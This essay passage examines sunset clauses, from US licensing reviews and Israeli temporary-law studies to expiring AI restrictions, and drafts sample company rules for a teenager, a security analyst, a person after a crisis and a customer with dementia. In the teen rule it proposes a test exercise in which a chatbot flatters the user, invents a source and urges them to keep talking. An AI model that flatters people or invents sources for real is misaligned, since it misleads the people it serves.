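Sunset reviews have rarely ended occupational licensing in the United States. Since the 1970s, about 36 states have passed sunset laws, which require regular reviews of licensing boards and other public bodies. Yet Thornton and Timmons found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state stopped licensing an occupation, and courts brought about two of those. Reviewers seldom recommended ending a licence, and legislatures usually ignored them when they did. Hawaii's auditors recommended deregulating barbers and beauty workers at least three times without success. Alabama dropped its barber licence in 1983 but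 brought it back in 2013.

Thornton and Timmons blame lobbying and the time reviews take. Licensed workers lobby harder than customers because they have a lot to lose if a licence ends, while each customer gains only a little. Reviews take up a great deal of legislators' time, and about half the states that adopted sunset laws later repealed or suspended them.

Texas has kept its system and reports better results. According to the Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, the state has carried out 603 reviews since 1977, abolishing 42 agencies and programmes outright and another 54 whose work it transferred or merged. In two recent legislative sessions, it also ended 68 types of licence, registration and permit, including those for guard dog trainers. These are the commission's own figures, and it has an interest in looking effective. Abolishing an agency may also change less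 than it seems. For example, in 2025 Texas let its lottery commission end by not passing a bill to continue it, but moved the lottery to another department.

*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compares all 50 states and finds that, of the review rules it examined, sunset provisions were the most effective at reducing the overall level of regulation. This may be compatible with the record on licences, because many regulations have no organised profession to defend them.

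Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* that most temporary laws passed by Israel's parliament also expired. But his findings cast doubt on the idea that making laws temporary improves regulation. A law can expire without anyone studying whether it worked.

It can also help a bad law to pass. *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) reports three survey experiments with about 2,000 Jewish Israelis in 2016. The researchers asked whether the security agency should be able to use physical measures when interrogating terrorism suspects. When the policy was new, 59.2% approved it. When it was already in force, 74.8% were willing to extend it, although the researchers told them nothing about whether it worked.

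Describing the policy as temporary made no clear difference when people considered only one version. But about 11% of those who had refused it then accepted it for a shorter or limited time. Motsenok and colleagues connect this to what another scholar calls the "sunset paradox", in which an expiry date makes a restriction easier to introduce, and people become more willing to keep it once it exists. Their respondents weren't legislators, and interrogation is very different from chatbots. Still, a two-year ban on AI companions could plausibly win votes that a permanent one wouldn't, and then be renewed out of habit.

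People also seem to have no firm idea of how long a temporary measure should last. When the shortest option was six months, 12.6% chose one year, but 32.5% chose one year when that was the shortest option. Whoever drafts the options may therefore have a lot of influence over the length.

A sunset clause for an AI restriction should therefore specify what evidence the legislature needs before it renews the rule. The evidence could include how many people the rule restricted, how many left and by which route, the estimated rates of both mistakes, and an outside evaluation of whether the rule reduced harm. Three years might be enough time to collect this while still keeping up with the technology, though that is a guess. Companies can revise their own rules faster. OpenAI, for example, could tie a restriction to the model it tested and give fresh reasons before applying it to the next one.

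Automatic expiry is riskier for laws that protect children than for barber licensing. Barbers lobby to keep their licences, but AI companies will often want a restriction on them to end, and it could end just because a busy legislature missed the date. A safer version would keep the rule in force for another six months and require a vote in that time. This would put less pressure on the legislature to act, but it would keep the protections from all lapsing by accident.

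### Specimen rules

A rule for the 17-year-old could read:

> The teen protections end on your 18th birthday. From 16, you can turn off homework reminders yourself. You can also take a 20-minute exercise in which a chatbot flatters you, invents a source and urges you to keep talking. If you pass, we will allow franker health answers for a three-month trial, and keep allowing them unless there are repeated signs of a problem. You can try twice a year. Sexual roleplay stays unavailable until you turn 18.

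The exercise is its weakest point, because nobody has shown that doing well in it predicts how a teenager behaves alone at night. If a trial found no such link, the company should drop the exercise and unlock features by age instead.

The analyst needs a promise that she can hold the company to:

> We will give you access to the basic defensive tier within five working days if you verify your identity, secure your account, and provide either proof that you responsibly reported a software flaw in the past two years or a letter from an organisation whose systems you protect. We can refuse only on specific evidence of fraud or misuse, and an outside reviewer can overrule us. Access lasts two years. It will cover each new model within 60 days of release unless we publish a reason for excluding it.

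The letter allows someone who looks after a small charity's computers to qualify without a public record. It is also the easiest part of the criteria to abuse, because a criminal could set up an organisation and write himself a letter. The company would have to check that the organisation was real and had existed for some time, and rely on monitoring to catch impostors who passed the check.

For the adult who has been in crisis, the rule could be:

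> If something you told us is making our answers more cautious, we will say so. The caution ends after five weeks. You can ask us to end it sooner, and we will do so after one day unless a trained reviewer finds a new sign of danger. If we have new evidence, we can renew it once, for up to five weeks, and we will tell you. Notes about danger to other people follow a separate rule.

The five weeks come from an invented recovery rate, which research could improve. The possibility of renewal is a harder problem because it gives him a reason to hide how he feels. The company could weaken that reason by making the caution mild enough that it doesn't bother him much.

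The bank customer with dementia may never recover, so her rule has to keep the limit narrow:

> The limit applies only to transfers above £500 to someone you haven't paid before. You, or either of the two people you have named, can ask for a new assessment whenever something changes. Once a year, we will check whether a smaller restriction would protect you just as well.

This works badly if she has nobody to name, or if one of the two wants her money and asks for the assessment on one of her better days.
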